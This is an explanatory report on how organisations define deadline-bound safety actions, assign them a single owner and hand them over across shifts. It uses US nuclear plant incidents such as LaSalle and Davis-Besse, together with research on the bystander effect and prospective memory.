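# Assigning Named Owners to Safety Actions with Deadlines Across Shifts and Teams

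## What a safety action with a deadline is, and why it gets lost

A time-bounded safety action is a safety task that someone must finish by a stated time or before a stated event, such as a reactor reaching a given power level or a company releasing a product. Nuclear plants, hospitals, airlines and emergency services handle such tasks every day, and AI developers have more recently taken on some too. Many of these tasks outlast the shift on which they begin, so the people who found the problem go home and the next shift has to meet the same deadline.

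Three examples from US nuclear power:

- An emergency diesel generator, which powers a reactor's safety equipment when the grid fails, does not start in a test. Operators commonly have 72 hours to restore it. If they cannot, they must begin shutting the reactor down.
- A fire detector in a cable room breaks. Until someone repairs it, a member of staff walks through the room every hour looking for smoke. Each round has its own deadline, so a patrol that lasts a week has 168 of them.
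- Staff discover that they have run the plant in a way its licence prohibits. They owe the regulator a written report within 60 days.

With twelve-hour shifts, the generator repair passes through six crews. The report passes through operators, engineers, licensing staff and managers, few of whom saw the event.

The owner of an action is the one person who must make sure it happens on time. Mechanics and electricians repair the generator, but the owner may be a maintenance supervisor who does none of the repair work. If a part has not arrived by hour 40, the supervisor must know that and call someone who can do something about it. The control room crew, the engineers and the plant manager all know that the generator is out, but knowing this doesn't make any of them responsible for chasing the part.

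The Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes a case in which a worker noticed a safety problem but did not consider it his to fix. In December 1984, workers at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, flushed some pipes with water. One of the plant's tanks held methyl isocyanate, which reacts violently with water, so the procedure was to close a valve and then insert a slip blind, a metal disc that seals the pipe. The maintenance supervisor who normally directed the job had moved to another assignment, and the operations supervisor ran it instead. An operator later testified that he had noticed the missing disc, but "It was not my job to do anything about it." The plant's owner, Union Carbide, has always disputed that the flushing caused the disaster, but the testimony illustrates the problem whether or not it did.

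### The nuclear vocabulary

Much of the evidence on deadlines comes from US nuclear plants, where the deadlines are legally binding and staff must report many of those they miss.

Technical specifications are a nuclear plant's legally binding operating limits. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text, the company proposes them when it applies for an operating licence, and they become an attachment to the licence once the NRC approves them. The limits come from the safety analysis, which calculates how the plant would behave in an accident. If the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the technical specifications set the same maximum.

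A limiting condition for operation is a technical specification that states which equipment must work and, if it does not, what operators must do and by when. Federal regulation (eCFR) defines these conditions as the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. When a reactor falls below that level, the company must shut it down or follow whatever remedy the technical specifications permit. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* covers the earlier step, when staff assess whether the equipment can still do its job.

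The completion time is the time a technical specification allows for a required action. Plants can be allowed this time because they have duplicate safety systems, so that no single failure disables a safety function. According to an NRC letter to plant operators, limiting conditions generally require all the duplicates to work. A plant with one generator out can still cope with an accident if nothing else breaks, and the regulator accepts that risk for up to 72 hours. Crews do overrun such limits, as one did at the LaSalle plant in Illinois in 1984.

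A plant must send the NRC a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain events, including operation that the technical specifications prohibit. Exceeding a completion time usually counts as prohibited operation, so these reports are a public record of missed deadlines, written by the plants' own staff.

The people in a US control room are licensed either as reactor operators, who may work the controls, or as senior operators, who may also direct the licensed work of other operators under the eCFR definition. The NRC set minimum numbers of both for every shift in 1983, in response to the Three Mile Island accident. The crew also includes unlicensed operators, who work out in the plant, and a shift technical advisor, who gives engineering advice when something abnormal happens. One plant's crew table, in the NRC files, lists each post and the licence it requires, and lets a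 senior operator fill a more junior post. Such a table specifies posts and qualifications, but the person in each post changes every shift.

A senior operator must be in the control room unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a case in which both reactor operators walked out while the plant was at power, leaving the senior operator with three unlicensed trainees. The senior operator paged a reactor operator to come back only after one of the trainees realised that nobody was directly supervising him.

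### Diffusion of responsibility

Actions get lost for many ordinary reasons, including missing parts and overwork. Two psychological mechanisms relate directly to ownership. One is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead.

The founding experiment took place at New York University, where Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students one at a time into small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and every voice except the student's own was a recording. One of the voices mentioned that it was prone to seizures. On its second turn it became incoherent, begged for help, choked and went silent. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it. What they varied was the number of other people the student believed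 to be listening. The main comparison rests on 52 women:

| Others believed to be listening | Students | Reported by the end of the fit | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure. When students believed four others were listening, 38% never reported it, and nobody in any group who had waited three minutes after the seizure went on to act. Many of the students who stayed silent had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help when time ran out. They suggested that people in a group feel less responsible for acting and less to blame for not acting, and that a person who cannot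 see what the others are doing can assume one of them has already started to help.

A larger group also contains more potential helpers, but they made up for each one's reluctance only by the end of the fit. If each of *n* people acts by a given time with probability *P*, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. For five listeners at 31% each, the chance by the end of the fit is about 84%, nearly the same as the 85% for a single listener. But 45 seconds in, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having helped, while the chance that anyone in a group of five had helped was zero. For a task with a deadline, that early delay does the most harm.

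Later research supports the bystander effect, though it is smaller than the 1968 figures suggest. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) summarises a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, which found that people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons, at rates of about 75% and under 53%. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found a standardised difference of −0.35, conventionally between small and medium. The effect weakened when the emergency looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another. In one staged assault reported in *The Psychologist*, half of the people sitting alone went to help a woman threatened by a small man, against 6% of those with company. When the attacker was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help.

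*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, coded 219 street conflicts from surveillance footage in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 90.9% of the time, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would. This doesn't refute the bystander effect, because the study measured whether anyone helped, with an average of 16 bystanders present, and not how likely each person was to help. The conflicts were also noisy and in plain view. An overdue inspection is neither, and the bystander effect is strongest in such quiet situations.

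Evidence from quieter settings points the same way, but less firmly. In *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022) e-mailed students a request for lecture slides. When the request was plain, 18 of the 50 students who received it alone sent the slides, compared with 5 of the 40 who saw a list of other recipients. The gap disappeared when the message opened by mentioning altruism, and the number of recipients had no statistically significant effect across the whole sample. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and two experiments, with 163 students and 440 working adults, in which people were less willing to raise a problem with management the more colleagues already knew of it. *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect* (Dolan,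 2026) reports an experiment in Japan that asked 867 people to give up points when only one donor was needed. Giving fell steadily as the number of possible donors rose from one to three to five. Ryuji Oguni, one of the researchers, recommends that workplaces define individual roles explicitly.

That advice is sensible, but it is an inference. None of these experiments appointed one bystander as responsible and measured what changed. What they do establish is that telling more people about a task is a poor substitute for giving it to one of them. (The Department of Energy uses "diffusion of responsibility" for something else, the readiness of a group to take risks that its members would refuse alone.)

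### Forgetting to do it later

A task can also get lost when only one person has it. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later. Unlike recalling a fact in answer to a question, it usually requires a person to think of the task unprompted while doing something else. In the standard laboratory test, which the psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced in 1990, participants work at an absorbing task and must also remember to press a key whenever a certain word appears. Other versions require a response after a set number of minutes, and these tend to be harder because nothing on the screen prompts the response and participants have to keep checking the clock.

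The best-known evidence from skilled work concerns airline pilots. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* (2003), Jessica Nowinski, Jon Holbrook and Key Dismukes searched a sample of the confidential incident reports that pilots file with a system run by NASA. They found 75 reports that described a failure of memory. In 74 of them, a trained pilot had forgotten to carry out a step they knew well, and in the other, the pilot had forgotten a piece of information. That proportion may overstate how much of pilots' forgetting involves skipped actions, because pilots choose what to report and a skipped action is more likely to cause an incident worth reporting. The reports also don't show how often pilots forget something per flight.

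Dismukes and his colleagues traced such lapses to interruptions, steps the pilot has to postpone, steps out of their usual order, and second tasks that need watching at the same time. He and Rahul Dodhia later reproduced the interruptions in the laboratory. They told participants to come back and finish a set of questions if they were interrupted, then cut them off partway through. Many never returned to the questions. Participants were more likely to return if the interruption began with a pause of a few seconds or ended with a reminder.

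Later research has not overturned the basic finding. Psychologists argue mainly about the mechanism, particularly whether people must keep watch for the right moment or a good cue can bring the intention back by itself. Older adults do worse than younger ones on laboratory tests, but a 2004 meta-analysis by Julie Henry and colleagues found that older adults do better on tasks set in everyday life. A common explanation is that they rely more on diaries, routines and notes, though motivation may also play a part.

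Naming a single owner therefore deals with diffused responsibility but not with forgetting. It may even make forgetting more serious, because the action now depends on the memory of one person, who goes home at the end of the shift. The relief crew never formed the intention to act, so they cannot remember it.

### The life of an action

Organisations address both problems with practices that follow the action from start to finish. First, somebody defines the action by stating what started the clock (the time between the event that triggers a deadline and the deadline itself), when the clock ends and what will count as done. A manager then names an owner and a deputy, who takes over if the owner is absent or fails to respond. Both names go into the action register, the shared list of open actions, next to the deadline and the proof of completion the owner must supply.

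Before the work begins, the people doing it hold a pre-job briefing, a short meeting to agree on steps, roles, risks and time limits. If the shift ends before the action is finished, the action goes through a handover, the transfer of information and responsibility that American sources call "turnover" or "handoff". The handover is complete only with acceptance, the receiver's explicit statement that they now own the action. The same applies when the work moves to another team. When the work is done, a second person makes an independent check, without relying on the first person's conclusion. An owner who at any stage doubts that the deadline can be met should escalate, which means passing the action to someone with more authority while that person still has time to act.

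## Defining the action: what starts the clock, when it ends and what counts as done

Somebody has to write down the action before a manager can name its owner. If the instruction is only to get the generator fixed soon, one shift has nothing to check the work against and the next can't tell whether it is late.

A good definition specifies six points. The table compares them with the rule for the emergency core cooling system at Browns Ferry Unit 1, a reactor in Alabama. *Violations of the Nuclear Safety Basis* (Heffner, Sautman and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule. It is a report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the federal body that advises on safety at US nuclear weapons sites.

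| Field | What it settles | Browns Ferry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or condition that creates the action | The system cannot do its job while the reactor is in a mode that requires it |
| Start time | The moment from which the deadline runs | When staff discover the failure |
| Deadline | The latest time, or the event that must not come first | Seven days |
| Internal deadline | An earlier time by which the owner must finish or escalate | None; the plant may set its own |
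| Proof of completion | The evidence that closes the action | The system is operable again |
| Consequence | What happens if the deadline passes | Hot shutdown within 12 hours, cold shutdown within 36 |

In a technical specification, the trigger is called the condition, the remedy is the required action and the deadline is the completion time. If seven days pass without a repair at Browns Ferry, a second condition takes effect, and its required actions are the two shutdown steps. Both completion times run from the end of the seventh day, so the reactor must be cold within eight and a half days of staff finding the fault. The company and the regulator settled this when they agreed the licence, so the crew on duty doesn't have to weigh the cost of a shutdown against the chance that the repair is nearly finished.

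A duration such as "seven days" also needs converting into a date and time. Otherwise each relief crew has to work out the deadline again, and the result will vary if crews disagree about when the clock started.

When equipment at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, is leaking or making an odd noise, staff must assess whether it can still do its job. According to Heffner and colleagues, the plant's procedure sets an internal deadline for this assessment, normally half the equipment's completion time and 48 hours at most. Equipment with a 24-hour completion time is therefore normally assessed within 12 hours. Most of the other weapons sites only suggested 72 hours for every assessment and did not start the clock until the assessment was over. Equipment with a 24-hour completion time could therefore remain in doubt for 72 hours before its deadline began to run.

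### Proof of completion: Davis-Besse, 2016

In 2016 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio failed to shut down its reactor within the required six hours, mainly because staff declared a piece of safety equipment operable while it was still disconnected for maintenance. This account comes from the NRC's 2018 risk analysis, *Two BWST Level Channels Non-Functional & Potentially Affecting ECCS Swapover*, which has a draft inspection report attached.

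The equipment measured the water level in a tank that supplies the emergency cooling pumps. When the tank is nearly empty, operators switch the pumps to water that has collected in a sump under the reactor. Four instrument channels measure the tank level, and an interlock blocks the switch until at least two indicate a low level. With two channels out of service and tripped, the interlock no longer prevented operators from switching before the sump held enough water.

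At 08:29 on 30 June, staff took channel 1 out of service for planned maintenance. At 23:44 a power supply failed and disabled channel 2. The technical specifications then required the crew to restore a channel immediately or put the reactor into hot shutdown within six hours. After several discussions about the power supply, operators realised at 01:40 that this rule applied, and they formally entered it at 02:45. They left it at 03:30, after declaring channel 1 operable.

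Channel 1 had no electrical or physical connection to the tank at the time. Staff justified the declaration by citing written instructions for switching the pumps by hand. NRC inspectors challenged this, and at 13:25 the plant declared the channel inoperable again. Technicians finished the maintenance and restored it at 13:51, 14 hours and 7 minutes after the second channel had failed.

The start of the six-hour clock was open to argument. The deadline was 05:44 counting from the failure of channel 2, 07:40 counting from the operators' realisation, and 08:45 counting from formal entry. The plant missed all three deadlines, so the choice of starting point made no difference to the outcome.

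The plant's procedures already required the right proof before staff declared a channel operable. Staff had to run a functional test and check that the channel's reading agreed with the other level instruments within two feet. A disconnected instrument could not pass either check, but staff recorded the results as satisfactory, citing the instructions for switching by hand. Operators who made the routine comparison saw that the channel was not responding properly and still recorded that it met the requirement.

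The NRC estimated that the episode added less than one in a million to the yearly risk of core damage and rated it as of very low safety significance, but it is still useful for designing an action register. Each entry should name the test result that closes the action, and accepting anything else should require a separate decision by someone more senior. The register should also keep the original start time when an action is reopened. If Davis-Besse had started a new six-hour clock at 13:25, the crew would have had until 19:25.

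### Time-critical operator actions

Some deadlines come from the physics of an accident and allow only minutes. A time-critical operator action is one that operators must finish within a fixed time for the plant's safety analysis to hold. *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade* (Hunton, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a Pennsylvania plant. If both the grid and the emergency generators fail, and a high-pressure cooling system starts automatically, operators have 10 minutes from the power failure to shut the cooling system off.

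Naming an owner is no help if nobody could finish such an action in time. Engineers test this by comparing the time available with the time required. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), known in the industry as NUREG-1852, sets out the method for work that operators do by hand outside the control room during a fire. Time available runs from the first cue, such as an alarm, to the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts. Time required has two parts. Diagnosis time covers working out what has happened and deciding to act, while implementation time covers fetching tools, travelling, doing the work and checking that it had the intended effect. The margin is the difference:

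margin = time available − (diagnosis time + implementation time)

Suppose a pump will fail 30 minutes after a fire alarm unless an operator opens a valve by hand. In a trial, the control room takes 5 minutes to confirm the fire and choose the action. The operator takes 4 minutes to collect equipment and reach the valve, 2 to open it and 1 to confirm that water is flowing. The time required is 12 minutes, which leaves a margin of 18 minutes.

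A trial in a clean, quiet building is easier than the same task during a fire. The operator may need breathing apparatus (say 3 more minutes), a longer route to avoid smoke (3 more) and extra time to turn a stiff valve (2 more). These allowances raise the time required to 20 minutes and cut the margin to 10. If a faster fire would destroy the pump in 18 minutes, the operator would be too late by this estimate, even though the trial took only 12 minutes.

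In the NRC's terms, the action in the faster fire is feasible but not reliable. An action is feasible if a crew can do it within the time available, even if they succeed in only one attempt out of three. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions with a high success rate.

Experts have not settled how much margin is enough. In 2004 an expert panel convened by the NRC concluded that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover the uncertainties. The action that took 12 minutes in the trial would then need 24 minutes, which fits within a 30-minute limit but not an 18-minute one. The NRC later dropped the rule it had been drafting and published the factor of two only as an illustration, warning analysts not to apply it automatically.

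#### Measuring the time required

Plants measure how long an action takes by having a crew perform it, or walk through it where operating the real equipment would be unsafe. The NRC recommends using at least one randomly selected crew, with the minimum number of staff and the normal procedures. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would have to reach and estimates of how quickly smoke detectors would respond.

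Plants use simulators for actions inside the control room. In February 2023, before the replacement of Limerick's safety controls, Hunton and colleagues had operators work through nine accident scenarios in a near-complete mock-up of the control room. Observers recorded the time of each step and compared the times with the plant's limits. Some of the simulated controls did not work, so operators announced what they were doing and simulator staff carried it out for them. This made the measured times slightly too long, which is safer than too short. The published version omits the times as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the margins.

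The Salem plant in New Jersey made the opposite error. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the plant changed its procedure for switching emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. After a small pipe break, operators would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch. The hardest case was when a particular valve failed to close by itself, because the crew then had extra steps. Salem's simulator could not model that failure, so the timed trials left those steps out. The analysis also ignored mistakes operators might plausibly make and have to correct. Under the panel's factor of two, a crew would have had to finish the trial in about 5 minutes 40 seconds.

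A plant can also appear to gain margin by assuming that operators have more time. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, a 1995 test showed that an emergency intake could not supply enough cooling water. The plant proposed having operators shut off less important equipment after an earthquake. It assumed they would have time because a canal would remain usable for at least an hour, but the canal was not designed to withstand an earthquake. The NRC decided that it should have reviewed the change beforehand and took enforcement action.

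Designers can use standard response times instead of measuring their own. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) gives minimum times to assume for operators responding to accidents that trigger an automatic reactor shutdown. In 1995, advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opposed using the standard to close a long-running safety issue because they could not review the technical basis for its numbers. The NRC has used an earlier edition as guidance, but it also accepts times from other sources if the analysis takes human performance into account.

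The measured time for a procedure goes out of date when somebody adds a step. *Benefits and Lessons Learned from PRA / Operations Interface at Nuclear Power Plants* (LaBarge, Ritter and Dolan, 2022) recommends that a plant's risk analysts review every substantive change to the procedures they rely on. It also suggests that a steering committee review new simulator timings as crews complete them.

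### When the clock starts

Suppose a safety pump fails on Monday, a technician discovers the fault on Wednesday, and a manager declares the pump inoperable on Friday. A three-day deadline expires on Thursday if the clock starts at the failure, on Saturday if it starts at the discovery, and on the following Monday if it starts at the declaration.

Under the Department of Energy's guidance for weapons sites, the clock starts at declaration. Heffner and colleagues visited or questioned staff at five sites in 2019 and found that most followed this approach, though their documents used "discovery" and "declaration" loosely. One department manager told them that a safety control could be broken for years without a violation, as long as staff repaired it within the permitted time after finding the fault.

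An incident at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, shows where this can lead. On 29 January 2018 an operator marked a container as unsatisfactory on an inspection checklist and told the shift duty operator. The rules required staff to stop work in the area immediately. The duty operator reviewed the checklist the next day and attached a red sticky note for the operations manager, but an emergency drill that morning delayed their discussion until 1 February. That day the facility manager declared that the rule applied, and work stopped. Under the official definition, staff had met the "immediately" deadline, even though work stopped three days after the operator's report. Hanford still reported a violation, reasoning that staff should have known on 29 January, and then found two similar earlier cases.

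Other sites were less consistent. In June 2017 a facility at Los Alamos held more radioactive waste than its limit allowed for just over a day, and nobody noticed until someone uploaded the missing data three days after the excess ended. The site reported a violation. Department staff later told Heffner and colleagues that reporting it had been overly cautious and that they would not report such an event again.

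A strange noise does not prove that a pump is broken, so somebody qualified has to decide. This argument for starting the clock at declaration justifies taking time over the assessment, but it does not require delaying the clock. Heffner and colleagues recommend declaring doubtful equipment inoperable at once and cancelling the declaration if the assessment clears the equipment. Doing so would be a problem where the required action is itself disruptive, such as a shutdown, but those are also the cases in which a long assessment leaves the plant most exposed.

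The NRC checks whether staff completed the required action within the full completion time after discovering the fault. Staff get the full time because they cannot act on a fault they don't know about, and shortening it would encourage them to rush. The NRC separately checks whether the equipment had already been out of service for longer than the completion time when staff should have found the fault. At Browns Ferry, a failed valve disabled the cooling system for 589 days, from 13 March 2009 until maintenance staff discovered it on 23 October 2010. The limit was seven days. The NRC would have found no violation if it had counted only from when staff declared the fault, but it concluded that the plant should have known earlier and issued a red finding, its most serious grade.

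It can be hard to tell when a problem began, even with good records, as hospitals have found with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Medicare scores US hospitals on whether patients with severe sepsis receive antibiotics and certain tests within three hours of "time zero". Unless a doctor has already recorded the diagnosis, time zero is when the last of three findings appears in the record: a suspected infection, signs of inflammation throughout the body, and evidence of a failing organ. All three must appear within six hours of one another.

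In *Variability in Determining Sepsis Time Zero and Bundle Compliance Rates* (2018), Chanu Rhee and colleagues had three reviewers apply these rules to 80 cases from three hospitals. The reviewers agreed on time zero in only 29 cases (36%). One judged that 11% of the cases had met the standard, and another judged that 23% had. The reviewers worked from finished records, whereas a nurse or doctor has to recognise time zero while treating the patient, often before colleagues have written the relevant notes.

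Each starting point therefore encourages different behaviour:

| Clock starts at | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Frequent inspection, because hidden failures count | The time may be unknown or disputed, and the deadline may pass before anyone can act |
| Discovery | Prompt reporting and action once somebody notices | People who do not look have no deadline to meet |
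| Declaration | A careful decision with one recorded time | Delaying the decision delays the deadline |

Nobody appears to have tested these rules against one another, so their likely effects on behaviour are inferred from cases. For most actions, the owner's deadline is best counted from discovery, provided that discovery means the moment any member of staff notices the problem. Otherwise a checklist can wait three days for a manager, as one did at Hanford. The NRC's 60-day reporting period also starts at discovery, as do some newer reporting duties for AI developers. The register should record the time of the declaration separately, with a limit on how long the assessment may take. A deadline that runs from discovery gives staff no reason to look for problems, so once the problem is under control, somebody should estimate when it began and whether an earlier check would have found it.

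## Choosing the owner: a person, a role or a team

Even when a deadline is precise, someone has to act in time to meet it. In August 1984, the crew at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois missed a deadline by more than two hours, although it knew the deadline, planned to finish 35 minutes early and had decided who would give the order.

### LaSalle, 1984

LaSalle's Unit 2 was in hot shutdown, with the reactor off but its water still hot. Maintenance staff had to work in the drywell, the sealed chamber around the reactor, using pneumatic tools that ran on nitrogen. Operators began purging the chamber with air at 08:35 on Saturday 11 August to cool it and give the staff enough oxygen. The technical specifications limited purging to 24 hours because it holds open valves that would otherwise seal the chamber, but this purge ran for about 26.5 hours (NRC, 1984). NRC inspectors examined this and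 several other errors at the plant over the following month.

Four people knew about the time limit when the purge began. The company's event report, which is in the agency's files as *Violation of Technical Specification 3.6.1.8 Action Statement* (1984), lists them by post: the shift control room engineer (who directed the reactor operators), the shift engineer, the operating engineer and the shift overview superintendent. The same control room engineer and shift engineer were on duty again the next morning, a Sunday, and at about 07:00 they confirmed that the control room engineer would tell the reactor operator to stop the purge at 08:00. The order never came, and the purge continued until 11:00, when the control room engineer realised that the limit had passed and the crew stopped the purge at once.

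Nothing had prompted the engineer in between. The plant's procedures required reactor operators to log the start of the purge and its continuation, but NRC inspectors found no entry in the operators' logs for four shifts. The operator who started the purge had also left it out of the log of degraded equipment. Operators coming on duty could therefore learn of it only from the control panel or the outgoing crew. The only written record of the clock was a status sheet that control room engineers used at shift change, and no procedure required them to keep it.

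The reactor operators relied on the control room engineer to track such time limits. The inspectors called this reliance "unusual" and suggested it arose because the plant had already given that engineer the deadlines for routine tests. A senior operating engineer who was also on site that morning knew about the purge but not that its time was running out.

The crew's only other way to comply was to cool the reactor to cold shutdown, which the company estimated would have taken about an hour. But plant management had instructed incoming shifts in writing not to do this, so meeting the deadline depended on one person remembering to give an order. The inspectors questioned whether the instruction was a cautious way to run a plant.

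The inspectors and the company disagreed about why the engineer forgot. The inspectors found no significant plant activity that might have distracted the crew, and they blamed forgetfulness and weak controls over time limits. At a meeting on 17 September, the company said that the engineer "became distracted and forgot". Neither account identifies a distraction. Both could be true, since a phone call can make someone forget a task without being a significant plant activity. But the difference affects the choice of remedy, because a lighter workload helps an engineer who is too busy and does little for one who forgets on a quiet Sunday morning.

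They also counted the limit differently. The company at first allowed an extra hour for closing the valves, so by its count the purge was 1.5 hours late instead of 2.5. Stopping at 08:00 would have met the limit by either count.

The safety consequences were minimal because the reactor was already off and no radioactive release exceeded its limit. The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1984) graded both the overrun and the missing log entries at Severity Level IV, the second lowest of the five levels then in use.

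An owner without a backup is a single point of failure, the engineering term for a component whose breakdown alone can make the whole system fail. Nuclear plants install duplicate generators and pumps to avoid this, but LaSalle relied on one person's memory to comply with a legal limit on its containment valves.

### Robinson, 1979

An owner may fail to carry out an action for reasons other than forgetting, such as illness. In August 1979, part of the fire detection system at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina was out of service, and a contractor had the job of patrolling the affected areas every hour. Starke (1979), in *Licensee Event Report*, writes that the contractor did not carry out the patrols properly between 01:00 and 05:30 on the midnight shift of 14 August, when he should have made four or five rounds. (According to one page of the report, he did not make them at all.)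 When the shift foreman asked why, he said he had felt sick and "could not move around very well".

The foreman sternly explained why the patrols mattered and told the contractor to say if he needed a replacement. Patrols resumed and continued properly for the rest of the shift. The plant's only other measure was to replace unreliable contractors, and it considered further action unnecessary.

This remedy relied on a sick man to report his own illness. He was working alone at night, and the report mentions no one who was expecting to hear from him. If he had been required to phone the control room after each round, the foreman would have noticed the first missing call within about an hour.

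Other plants had similar trouble with fire patrols. A *Licensee Event Report* in the NRC's files records three lapses at San Onofre in California in October 1982. In one, a person on fire watch left the post to talk to another person. The D. C. Cook plant in Michigan filed a report titled *Failure of Fire Watch Personnel to Perform Assigned Duties*.

### A person, a post or a team

An organisation can assign an action to a named individual, to whoever holds a certain post, or to a group. For the LaSalle purge, the choices would have looked like this:

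| Owner | How the instruction might read | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | "Hayes will stop the purge" | Hayes can agree to it, and others know whom to ask | Hayes goes home, falls ill or changes jobs |
| Post | "The control room engineer on duty will stop the purge" | Somebody holds the post at every hour | The present holder may not know about the action |
| Team | "The Unit 2 crew will stop the purge" | Several people are able to act | Each can assume that another will do it |

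A role suits an action that lasts longer than one shift, because an instruction addressed to a role stays correct through every shift change. The purge, for example, started on one day shift and should have ended on the next, with two crews in between. But whoever holds the role at the time has to remember the action and agree to do it, and that person may be a substitute who has never heard of it.

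LaSalle's operators treated the control room engineer's post as the owner of the clock, although nobody had formally assigned it. The change of people did no harm in this case because the same engineer was there at the start and the end. If a different engineer had been there on Sunday morning, the crew would have depended on the optional status sheet as well as the engineer's memory.

For work that runs across shifts, the action register should show both the post and the person who holds it now. The post stays the same for the life of the action, while the name changes at each handover, once the new holder has accepted the action. The same licensing engineer can usually handle a report due in 60 days from start to finish, so the register should name that engineer, and the post matters mainly if he or she leaves.

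A team can do the work, but "Operations" or "the night crew" is a poor entry in the owner column. A team name spreads responsibility across several people, as in the bystander experiments, and leaves the next shift with nobody in particular to ask.

### The argument for a single owner

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than three decades, was a well-known advocate of individual responsibility. *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* (Cantonwine, 2014) quotes his 1961 testimony to Congress about responsibility: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." Rickover also argued that if nobody can point to the person responsible after something goes wrong, then nobody was really responsible beforehand.

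In *Doing a Job*, Rickover (1982) says he came to this view before the Second World War, when he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships. One man was in charge of design, another of production, a third of maintenance and a fourth of money. Mistakes in design turned up during production, and mistakes in production turned up during maintenance. Each man could do his own job while these mistakes went uncorrected. Rickover reorganised the section so that one man was responsible for everything to do with one type of equipment.

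When several groups must help meet a deadline, the best argument for giving it a single owner is that someone has to be responsible for delays between their tasks. For example, a generator repair might need a part from purchasing, a mechanic from maintenance and a test by operations. Each group could finish its share in reasonable time and the repair could still be late because the part sat in a storeroom for a day before anyone told the mechanic.

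Apple made a similar practice famous in business. *How Apple works* (Lashinsky, 2011) reports that the company called an action's owner the "directly responsible individual", or DRI, and put a DRI's name next to each item on the action lists from its meetings. Employees looking for the right contact would ask who the DRI was. The software company GitLab has adopted the term, and its *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* explains that the DRI seldom does all the work but must get it done or find the resources for it.

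Many organisations record the same idea in a responsibility chart, usually a RACI chart, which lists tasks down the side and people or posts across the top. Each cell shows whether that person is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. A task may have several people responsible but should have only one accountable, and that person is the owner in the sense used here. The labels cause confusion because "responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. The chart also doesn't include deadlines, so it can show who answers for stopping a purge but not that the purge must stop by 08:35.

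None of this is strong evidence. Rickover was describing his own methods, and Lashinsky relied largely on former employees, few of whom would speak on the record. Apple's success has many other possible explanations. According to the same article, Apple launched an e-mail service in 2008 that performed so badly that Steve Jobs, the chief executive, replaced the head of the group in front of the staff. Knowing whom to blame let Jobs act quickly, but it had not prevented the failure.

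Rickover did not think that naming someone was enough. He wanted all work independently reviewed and important decisions written down, because what people remember is lost when they leave. He also thought complex jobs needed people who stayed in them for years, and he complained that officers who rotated every few years could blame their predecessors. Shift workers rotate every few hours, so his argument can support a single owner for shift work only if the organisation adds the written record and independent review he insisted on.

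### The argument for shared watch

Under shared watch, everyone on the crew knows the deadline, and anyone who sees that it might be missed speaks up. The case for this is that every owner sometimes forgets, falls ill or misreads a clock, and if several people know what should happen, one of them can catch the lapse.

Researchers have found something like this in organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where the people bringing in a plane keep telling one another what they see and checking what they hear. Eduardo Salas and other psychologists who study teams call this mutual performance monitoring. They add that it works only if team members understand one another's tasks well enough to recognise a mistake.

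Another failure at LaSalle, two months before the purge, illustrates both the benefit and the condition. On 4 June 1984, an engineer was testing the system that detects leaks in the equipment for cleaning the reactor's water. At 07:35 he switched both of the system's channels to bypass, so they could not close the valves automatically if they detected a leak. The technical specifications allowed this for one hour, but the channels stayed in bypass for more than seven.

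Several people could have stopped it. NRC inspectors found that the shift engineer and the control room engineer both knew the rule. The shift engineer toured the control room but didn't recognise what two lights on the panel meant. The control room engineer saw both switches in the test position, but he thought the test would be short and assumed that one would soon go back to normal. But an instrument mechanic had begun a second job on the same system, and both switches stayed in test.

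The reactor operator, who was best placed to notice, did not know about the one-hour limit. According to the plant's revised event report, *Loss of Reactor Water Cleanup Isolation Leak Detection* (1984), the control room engineer had told him to leave the switches alone unless the mechanic or the testing engineer directed otherwise, but had not mentioned the limit. Those instructions gave the operator a good reason to leave the switches in bypass all day.

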